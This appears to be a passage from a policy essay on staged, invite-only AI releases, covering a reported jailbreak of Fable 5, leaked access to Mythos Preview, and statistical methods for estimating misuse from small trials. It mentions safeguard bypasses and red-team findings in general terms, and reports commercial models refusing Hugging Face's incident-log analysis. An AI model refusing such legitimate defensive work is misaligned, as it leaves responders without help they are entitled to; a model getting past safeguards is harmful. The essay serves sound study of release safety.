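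Anthropic relied on recruited attackers to test the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Some customers also had early access to Fable 5, and their comments that Anthropic published are about how well it handled programming, finance, law and physics.

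The first serious challenge to the safeguards came two days after the launch. According to media reports compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide cybersecurity help that its safeguards were supposed to block. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

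The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official said that other companies' models did not pose the same risk, because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, even a small gap in the safeguards is alarming because the model is so capable. The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

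Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the directive gave no details of the security concern, that the bypass was narrow and gave nobody anything new, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

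Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the claim that weaker models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce that too.

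Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the result also had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). His review makes a good case that this bypass did little harm, but it is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have found.

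The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Amazon's warning came when Fable 5 was already on general sale. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and could have been working with Mythos Preview for two months, but the model partners received had no blocks to get past. Once Fable 5, the guarded version, was released, Amazon's researchers needed at most a few days to find a way past its blocks, unless they had received it before the launch. It is unclear whether they were testing on their own initiative, since one report said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

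Someone would probably have found this bypass earlier if Anthropic had asked its Glasswing partners to spend a few weeks attacking the guarded version. After the episode, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models. That would fill part of the gap, but government testers are also people whose job is to look for weaknesses, so they can show that a safeguard fails but not who will exploit the failure.

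The episode also showed that a warning can be hard to act on when people disagree about its importance. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic proposed the scale after arguing that the bypass added little to existing tools, so other developers and governments may want to check whether the weighting suits them.

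### GPT-5.6: thirteen days with about 20 organisations

Ten days before the Fable shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to examine the security risks of the most capable AI models for up to 30 days before their public release. ABC News reported that participation was voluntary and that officials had not finished designing the process. But the official who distinguished Mythos from other models said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government first. After the shutdown, a developer could reasonably doubt how voluntary the review was.

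OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It did not disclose the names or types of the 20 or so approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI accepted government approval of its customers as a temporary step but did not want it to become the long-term norm. Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies.

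OpenAI meant the preview to test both its limits on misuse and their effect on normal work. The customers had an incentive to complain about needless refusals, and OpenAI said it would use their feedback to reduce such refusals. But the customers could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, and those who used these versions would have seen fewer of the refusals that the public would see.

OpenAI opened the models to everyone on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. It is unclear what the company had learned from the preview. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models before the wide release, and the company did not answer the outlet's questions in time for publication. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said at the launch that it had spent about 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its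 safeguards. It had already given roughly the same figure on the first day of the preview, so that work is not evidence of what the 20 organisations contributed.

Outside tests from this period mostly measured capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a version of the strongest GPT-5.6 model without its guardrails. It scored 68.3 percent on a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge, against 59.7 percent for GPT-5.5. This is a good reason to want strong safeguards, but it doesn't show how many people will try to get past them.

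Needless blocking hindered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an emergency that July. An autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. It did not name the companies whose models had refused, so the incident doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would have responded. But a preview can easily miss this kind of failure unless an invited organisation happens to suffer a break-in while the preview is running.

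OpenAI traced the attack mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. No outside customer's misuse was involved, so choosing the first users more carefully would not have prevented it.

### Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was the first that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but reserve the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses.

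Google followed on 30 September. It initially withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), then widened access in October. A few weeks is enough time to fix faults that early users report, but rather short for misuse to develop.

By autumn, three leading American developers had restricted at least part of a new model for safety reasons. OpenAI's plan for Astra resembled Anthropic's earlier arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

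### Leaks, intruders and resold invitations

A restricted release can contain misuse only if the restrictions hold. They were least effective when developers shared the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on machines it could control, but outsiders still gained access. A handful of people in a private online chat group started using the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and still had access when Bloomberg reported on them two weeks later. Security executive David Lindner, quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was almost inevitable. Anthropic had admitted only about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of people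 at those companies could probably use the model.

At that point the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not have access, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access and had no evidence of any effect on its systems. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic heard about the group from outside.

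The group told Bloomberg that it had used the model to build simple websites. If so, Anthropic's classifiers for worms and exploits would have had little to detect. Such monitoring is a poor way to find an intruder who makes only harmless requests. A spy agency with the same access might well have made similarly harmless requests until it had an important use for the model.

The group was also, in a sense, an accidental trial with unvetted users, and apparently no attacks resulted. But a handful of curious people is far too small a sample to be reassuring, and the account of what they did comes from the group itself.

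Invitations can also end up for sale. Sellers listed codes for the Sora app on eBay soon after it opened. When the Chinese AI agent Manus launched by invitation in March 2025, some sellers asked thousands of dollars for a code. A person who pays that much may be keen to use the product or may expect to make the money back, but the developer sees a valid invitation either way.

Reselling access weakens a developer's control, but it may improve the evidence about misuse, because people who buy their way in make the first group of users a little more like the public. GPT-3's customers had a similar effect when they brought in users whom OpenAI had never vetted. Resale helps only if the developer monitors what these users do and a few early cases of misuse are tolerable. Such cases were arguably tolerable with a video app, but they were not with a model that can break into a bank.

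Vetting seems to have held up better against attackers who need to make a great many requests. Anthropic prohibits access to its models from China, but it found that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to distil its widely available models. It had seen no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, probably because it is harder to fake thousands of vetted infrastructure companies than to open thousands of fake accounts on a public service.

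An attacker who needs only a few hundred good answers has an easier task. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, the attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers could use the same method with a key stolen from a vetted customer. Limiting access to a few partners makes such a theft harder and probably easier to trace, but the restriction also depends on each partner's security.

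### How much time does restriction buy?

Even if a restriction holds perfectly, the protection it gives is temporary, because other developers catch up. Anthropic said on 2 June that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

One competitor came close to Mythos Preview much sooner. On 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI published results from ExploitBench, the test of turning flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent and Mythos Preview 74.2 percent. Mosk's figure for Mythos Preview on the same test was 57.2 percent, so scores evidently depend a lot on how the test is run, but OpenAI says it used the same set-up for all the models it compared.

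OpenAI's model did not end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI guarded it too. A comparable model with downloadable weights would be more damaging, since users can strip out its safeguards. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its estimate from tests in 2025 was six to ten months. If the newer lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. This projection is rough, because the institute's evidence on long, multi-step attacks came from a handful of simulated networks, and a model that matches another on tests may not match it in real attacks.

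In Commey's mathematical model of release decisions, withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A state agency might steal a model, distil one, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release, while a small hospital's security team may have none of these options. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives the attackers an advantage in access.

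Restriction probably does the most good against opportunistic criminals, who have neither money nor expertise. They may have no substitute for the model, so a release would give them nearly the full benefit. Releasing the model is therefore not necessarily better than restricting it. In Commey's simulations, the best policy depends heavily on the assumptions. Permanently controlled access came out best in 8 percent of cases under a narrow range of assumptions and in 32 percent under a wide one.

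The model also includes a formula for the kind of head start that Anthropic wanted to give its partners. The chosen defenders get the AI model first, and everyone gets it after a fixed period. The head start succeeds if the defenders have their protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the period ends. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the period lasts τ years. The chance of success is then:

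μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the period ends. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A year of exclusive access then succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited period would not do noticeably better.

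Commey's main simulation uses more favourable rates, in which defenders take about five months and attackers about 13. Putting both sets of rates into the formula, in every combination, gives these chances of success:

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Three months' exclusive access | One year's exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% |
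| 2 years | 13 months | 10% | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also treats protection as a single job that is either finished or not, and it leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders. If the people who got into Mythos Preview on its first day had had worse intentions, they could have ended the head start almost immediately. The formula also omits what the developer learns from its early users, so it measures only the value of a head start, not that of a warning.

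Still, the table helps in thinking about Glasswing. When attackers are quick and defenders slow, extending the exclusive period from three months to a year raises the chance of success from 8 to 11 percent. Speeding up the defenders while keeping the period at three months raises it to 31 percent. By late May, 75 of 530 serious flaws had been fixed, so helping maintainers repair software faster would probably have protected more people than keeping the model exclusive for longer.

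## How well can a small invited group predict misuse by everyone?

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1,000 invited users, monitors them for a month and finds no misuse. How much this shows depends on how many people the developer invited, how reliably it would have noticed misuse, and how closely the invited users resemble the people who will come later. Vets and drug regulators have worked with small samples and imperfect monitoring for decades, and the mathematics for handling both is fairly simple. The resemblance between invited and later users is much harder to judge and probably matters more.

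### The chance of noticing at least one case

Let p be the share of users who misuse the system and s the detection rate, here the chance that the developer notices any particular misuser. A randomly chosen user then has a chance of p × s of being a misuser whom the developer notices, and a chance of 1 − ps of not being one. If users behave independently, the chance that the developer notices nobody among n users is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of noticing at least one misuser is:

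1 − (1 − ps)^n

Vets use the same formula to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*. Here n is the number of animals or herds tested, s is the chance that testing picks up an infected one, and p is the "design prevalence", a low level of infection that the programme ought to be able to detect. A country could prove that an infection was absent only by testing every animal with a perfect test, so it instead shows that it would very probably have found the infection if it were present at the design prevalence.

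The table gives the chance of noticing at least one misuser if the developer notices half of them.

| Invited users | 1 in 100 misuse the system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

These group sizes are realistic. OpenAI started the DALL·E 2 preview with 200 people, and Anthropic started Claude for Chrome with 1,000. The 20 or so partners in the GPT-5.6 preview were organisations, so more than 20 people presumably had access.

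If one user in 100,000 would misuse a model in a particular way, a trial with 1,000 users would almost certainly miss it. Among 100 million users, about 1,000 people would do it. That many spammers might be tolerable, but that many people trying to make a pathogen would be alarming. A developer therefore needs to decide before the trial what rate of misuse it wants to be able to detect, based on how harmful the misuse would be.

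It also needs to decide what counts as a case, as cattle programmes must do in advance. During Sora's first weeks, OpenAI's policy allowed many of the videos that demeaned Martin Luther King Jr., so counting only rule-breakers would have missed the people who made them.

A developer is usually more likely to detect a misuser than any single harmful request, because a persistent misuser makes several. If a classifier has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each harmful request, it will catch about 65 percent of people who make ten such requests, but only 10 percent of people who need just one answer.

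The formula also helps a developer decide how much to change its mind after a trial. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an even chance that nobody will misuse the model in a certain way, and that otherwise one user in 1,000 will. If such misuse would occur, a trial with 1,000 users and a detection rate of one half has a 39 percent chance of revealing it. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, a trial that finds no such misuse should raise the developer's confidence that nobody will do it from 50 to 62 percent. With 10,000 users, that confidence should rise to more than 99 percent.

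### How much misuse a quiet trial leaves possible

A developer that finds no misuse can use the formula in reverse to work out how common misuse could still be. Suppose for now that it notices every misuser, so s is 1. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a trial of this size would produce no cases only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So np is about 3, and:

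p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it when a side effect they worry about has not appeared in their trials, as Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

If none of 1,000 invited users misuses the model, the upper bound on the share of users who would misuse it is 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the model later gets 100 million users who behave like the first 1,000, up to 300,000 of them could misuse it. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero.

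If the developer notices only a share s of misusers, the upper bound becomes 3/(ns), so halving s doubles the bound. A developer that notices half of all misusers can rule out only rates above 0.6 percent, or 600,000 people among 100 million. If it notices one in ten, the bound rises to 3 percent, or three million people. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long.

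OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 was not very thorough, because the company could see only what people discussed in public. Suppose it would have noticed one in every 1,000 people who misused the model. Even if 300,000 people had used GPT-2 without a known case of misuse, the upper bound on the share who misused it would still have been 1 percent.

### Users who arrive in groups

The formula treats every user as a separate piece of evidence, but invited users often join in groups. A new Sora user, for example, could invite four friends. Friends often share tastes and jokes, so after watching one of them, a developer learns less from watching the others.

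Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. They measure the similarity within groups with an intra-cluster correlation, the share of all the variation in behaviour that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all behave identically. For groups of m people and a correlation of ρ, researchers multiply the number of participants they would otherwise need by a "design effect", for which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the formula:

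1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. A thousand users provide about as much information as 333 unrelated ones, so the upper bound on the misuse rate after a trial without misuse rises from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. The correlation is an assumption, and the real figure probably differs between kinds of misuse. It may be higher for crude video memes, which can spread through a whole group of friends, than for fraud, which a person may plan without telling friends.

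Corporate partners may be an even more extreme case, because colleagues work under the same rules and do similar jobs. If 20 companies each gave 100 employees access, and the correlation were again 0.5, the design effect would be 50.5, so the 2,000 employees would count as about 40 people.

Statisticians use the design effect mainly for averages, and it overstates how much information grouping loses when a trial finds no cases. The beta-binomial, a standard model of grouped behaviour, gives about 460 effective users instead of 333 in the example with friends, and about 100 instead of 40 in the example with companies, so the loss is still large. Grouping can also make misuse look too common. If one of the first groups happens to enjoy harassing people, the developer will see a burst of cases and may overestimate how many later users will do the same.

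### What small drug trials miss

In drug testing, problems often appear after a small trial has gone well. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared among 1,000 patients could still affect 3,000 in a million.

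*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, the FDA had acted on new safety problems with 71 of them, or 32 percent. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

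The small size of the trials doesn't explain all of these problems, because some harms take years to develop and doctors prescribe approved drugs to patients whom the trials would have excluded. But the figures show that problems often appear later even when a carefully run trial finds none. It is somewhat reassuring that the FDA dealt with nearly all of the later problems by issuing warnings and withdrew only three drugs.

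Drug approvals that look rushed have a mixed safety record. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, had 2.2 times the rate of later safety actions, and drugs that it approved close to its own deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. Perhaps regulators can decide quickly on drugs that raise few doubts, so a short review is partly a sign of a safer drug. Similarly, a short AI preview may mean that the developer was careless or that it had little reason to worry about the model.

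A more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them. This rate is higher than the previous figure, but the two aren't comparable because the newer one also counts milder warnings.

A trial may also be too small to separate a drug's effect from what would have happened anyway. Hammad and colleagues give the example of 6,000 patients followed for six months, or 3,000 patient-years. If none of them has liver failure, the upper bound on the rate is one case per 1,000 patient-years. But if the natural rate is one per 100,000, the drug could raise it almost a hundredfold without the trial detecting it. Fraud and harassment also happen without AI, so a developer that found no fraud in a small trial could learn very little about whether its model would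 increase fraud in the world.

Drug trials are in some ways much better placed than invite-only AI releases to find problems. Researchers examine patients and ask them how they feel, and a patient usually has no reason to hide a rash, whereas people who misuse an AI system often have reason to hide it. Patients who volunteer for trials can differ from those who later take the drug, but researchers don't normally reject volunteers because they seem likely to have side effects. Vetting for an invite-only release does something close to this when it turns away the people most likely to misuse the model. Veterinarians looking for a rare infection do the opposite, and concentrate their testing on the herds most likely to have it.

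### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

A developer can sometimes forecast a dangerous answer without having seen one. A chatbot that receives the same harmful request 1,000 times might refuse 999 times and comply once. The chance that a given request produces the dangerous behaviour is called the request's elicitation probability, and a developer can estimate it by sampling many answers.

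Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, show in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* how to use these probabilities to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many requests. They rank the requests in a small test by elicitation probability and look at how the most dangerous ones change as the sample grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches, then for large n it approximately follows the rule:

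−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k depend on the model and the kind of request, and the researchers estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test. As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds 1 percent of the time. With ten times as many requests, the negative logarithm of the highest success probability falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will succeed about 5 percent of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 13 percent.

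The researchers tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used small samples to forecast the worst result in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent of forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close. Their method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the whole sample. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but many developers would otherwise see no dangerous answers and have no forecast.

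Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't measure real help with a weapon. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

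Requests that are each unlikely to produce a dangerous answer can together make one likely. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. A trial with a few hundred such requests would probably produce only refusals.

The forecasts hold only if later requests come from the same distribution as those in the test and attackers do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could collect realistic requests from earlier use or a small beta test, but note that a beta test doesn't account for changes over time. An invite-only release could supply such requests, but only from invited users. With data from 20 companies, a developer could forecast what would happen if thousands of similar companies used the model, but would still have to guess what teenagers, fraudsters or foreign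 spies would ask.

### How the first users differ from later ones

Research on new products gives good reason to expect early users to differ from later ones. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5 percent of people to adopt something innovators and the next 13.5 percent early adopters. He described innovators as venturesome people who could afford a bad purchase. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025. The first million users of a product that grows this large are only 0.14 percent of its eventual audience, a small fraction of even Rogers's innovators.

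ChatGPT's users changed a lot as their number grew. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version from its launch in November 2022 until July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male, but Gizmodo reported that the share with typically masculine first names fell from about 80 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in June 2025. Use grew faster in lower-income countries, and messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to more than 70 percent of the total.

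ChatGPT was open to the public from the start, so these differences arose even though nobody chose the first users. An invited group would probably be even less typical. But the study measured ordinary use and does not show whether misuse became more or less common.

A developer can correct for some such changes. Suppose one in 200 non-work messages involves misuse, compared with one in 1,000 work messages. If non-work messages rise from 53 to 70 percent of the total, the overall share of misuse rises from about 0.31 to 0.38 percent. A developer with both kinds of message in its trial could measure the two rates and predict this increase. The correction fails when a kind of use is missing from the trial, because the developer has no misuse rate for it. A preview for corporate security teams, for example, would have almost no messages from lonely people or from students avoiding homework.

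Early popularity can mislead developers too. Forecasters often use Frank Bass's 1969 model, in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others imitate those who already have it. In this model, strong early sales lead to more sales later because they bring more imitators.

*Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that early sales of a new product can signal either success or failure, depending on who is buying. The study used purchases by about 128,000 loyalty-card customers of an American convenience store chain. For each customer who had bought at least two of some 5,000 new products, the researchers calculated the share that had failed, meaning the product disappeared within three years. They then looked at who bought 2,935 later products in the first 15 weeks. Sales to customers who had mostly bought successful products were a sign that the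 new product would succeed, while sales to customers with at least half failures were a sign that it would fail. The researchers call this second group harbingers, and it made up about 56 percent of the customers with such a record.

For a product with average total sales, raising the harbingers' share of purchases from 25 to 50 percent lowered the predicted chance of success by about 31 percent. When the researchers counted as harbingers only customers who had bought a flop at least three times, the drop was 56 percent. All of these products had already passed the retailer's initial market tests, so unusual tastes among early buyers may help explain why some failures got through. The pattern held in many robustness checks, including one with customers in a different part of the country. The American Marketing Association's *Where Your Customers Live Can Predict Product Success* summarises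 a follow-up study that found harbinger zip codes as well. Residents of these zip codes also bought different clothes and supported different political candidates from their neighbours.

AI developers could use the same method if the same accounts take part in several releases. They could check whose early habits later became common and give those users more weight the next time. They should not ignore the other users, because Anderson and colleagues found that their predictions got worse without the harbingers.

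The comparison with shopping is limited, though, because a snack fails if only a few people like it, while a method of making weapons can do enormous harm even if it never becomes popular. The developer may most need to notice an odd early user whose behaviour nobody else copies, even if that user is a poor guide to typical behaviour.

### Why invited users may behave better

Even if a developer invited a perfect cross-section of the public, the conditions of a trial could change how people behave. Someone considering misusing a system gains something if the misuse succeeds and loses something if the developer notices. On a simple calculation, misuse is worth the risk when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the loss.

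Invited users who misuse a model are usually more likely to be caught than public users, and they usually have more to lose. The developer knows who they are and monitors a small group more closely. A partner in Project Glasswing that misused Mythos Preview could have lost its reputation and its access to a model its competitors were using. Someone who loses a free account on a public service can often open another in a few minutes.

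Closer monitoring helps the developer notice misuse, but it also discourages people from misusing the system. A low count of misuse may therefore show that monitoring is a good deterrent, but it does not show that the same people would behave well without it. This matters most if the developer plans to relax its checks at wide release. In a trusted access programme, where identity checks continue, the good behaviour may well continue too.

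Serious attackers may also be missing because vetting excludes them or because they decide to wait. OpenAI meant the GPT-5.6 preview to last only weeks, so an attacker with a good jailbreak had little reason to use it early and risk OpenAI training the model to resist it. Developers can block a known jailbreak quickly, as Anthropic did when it blocked Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 within three weeks.

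Attackers have less reason to wait for wide release when the advantage of access is temporary. Software makers were using Mythos Preview to repair flaws, so a spy agency that wanted to exploit those flaws had good reason to get access early. The members of the private chat group managed to do so.

Anthropic's reports on misuse mostly support the idea that vetting excludes organised misusers. The dating-app studio, the criminals with a stolen key and the operators linked to Alibaba all relied on volume, false identities or someone else's access. Nearly all the published cases involved models that anyone could pay to use. The studio would probably not have passed the checks for Project Glasswing under its own name.

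OpenAI reviewed what its GPT-3 API customers planned to build, but still had to stop hundreds of misusers. Some of these misusers may have been the customers' own users, or may have arrived after the waiting list ended. Even so, reviewing applications alone seems unlikely to keep out all misuse.

Neither company's reports can show how much of the good behaviour in small trials comes from choosing honest users and how much from making users cautious. They also can't show how many attackers waited for the wide release, because attackers who stay out of a trial leave no record in it.

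### When enthusiasts find misuse sooner

However, early users are often enthusiasts who enjoy testing a system's limits and sharing what they find. If a kind of misuse is easy, amusing and visible, a thousand enthusiasts may discover it before a million ordinary users would. On Sora, people produced convincing fake police footage within 24 hours.

Research on product development supports part of this argument. The economist Eric von Hippel proposed in 1986 that companies learn from "lead users", customers at the leading edge of a market, because they are more likely to identify breakthrough ideas. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of the manufacturer 3M that projected eight times as much revenue from ideas developed with lead users as from ideas developed in the traditional way. Misuse also involves invention, so a model's most inventive users may show where misuse is heading.

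Enthusiasts can also find problems that hardly matter. Jones and colleagues point out that researchers who search hard for bad behaviour may find cases too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others because they searched in the wrong place. For example, an enthusiast who spends a weekend getting a chatbot to swear has found a real flaw that a fraudster may never need.

The upper bound can take account of these differences if the developer adds a number r, for how likely an invited user is to misuse the system compared with an average later user. If r is 10, invited users are ten times as likely to do it, and if r is 0.1, they are a tenth as likely. The upper bound on misuse by later users then becomes:

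p ≈ 3/(nsr)

The following results are for a trial in which the developer sees no misuse among 1,000 users and would have noticed half of any misusers.

| Invited users compared with later users | Upper bound on misuse after wide release | Among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely to misuse the system (r = 10) | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| Equally likely (r = 1) | 0.6% | 600,000 |
| A tenth as likely (r = 0.1) | 6% | 6 million |
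| Never misuse it (r = 0) | None | Unknown |

The same trial can give a fairly strict bound on one kind of misuse and almost none on another. If the first users are enthusiasts, r may well be above 1 for tasteless videos or clever jailbreaks. If the developer vets everybody, r is probably far below 1 for organised fraud. If only companies have access, r is close to zero for bullying between schoolchildren, and inviting more companies will barely help.

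Developers could estimate r from their past releases by counting misuse in the same way before and after opening a system to everyone. Outsiders could do this for DALL·E 2 if OpenAI also published a count of violations from after the wide release, to compare with the one from the preview.

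## Does the choice of first users change how far a behaviour spreads?

The bounds on misuse in the last section assume that later users decide for themselves what to do with a system. But if an invited user works out how to get past a chatbot's safeguards and posts the method, thousands of others may try it on the day of wide release. The developer's choice of first users could then affect how much misuse follows.

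AI developers have not published experiments on this, so the best evidence comes from economics and public health. In a seeding experiment, researchers give a product or advice to a few people first, called seeds, and measure how many others take it up. They do this in dozens or hundreds of separate communities and randomly assign each one a method of choosing seeds. Remote villages work well because people in one village rarely copy people in another. A company that launches a chatbot on the internet has only one population and can't repeat the launch with different first users.

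### Seeding experiments in villages

*The Diffusion of Microfinance* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2013), one of the best-known studies of seeding, examined whether it matters where the first people to hear about a new loan programme sit in their village's social network. The researchers mapped the networks of 43 villages in South India before the programme arrived. More people joined in villages where the first people informed had higher network centrality, meaning they were better placed in the network, though the study was not quite an experiment. The simplest measure of centrality is a person's number of contacts. The study used eigenvector centrality, which also accounts for how well connected those contacts are by making each person's score proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores.

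The programme always started with village leaders, so nobody had chosen which villages got well-connected seeds. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2020) point out in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* that this makes it hard to say what caused the difference. Villages with well-connected leaders may have been unusual in other ways.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that once people knew about the loans, whether their acquaintances had joined made no significant difference to their decision. People who had not joined still passed on the news, accounting for roughly a third of its spread. Misuse could easily spread in a similar way, since a journalist who explains how a jailbreak works can spread it without ever misusing the model.

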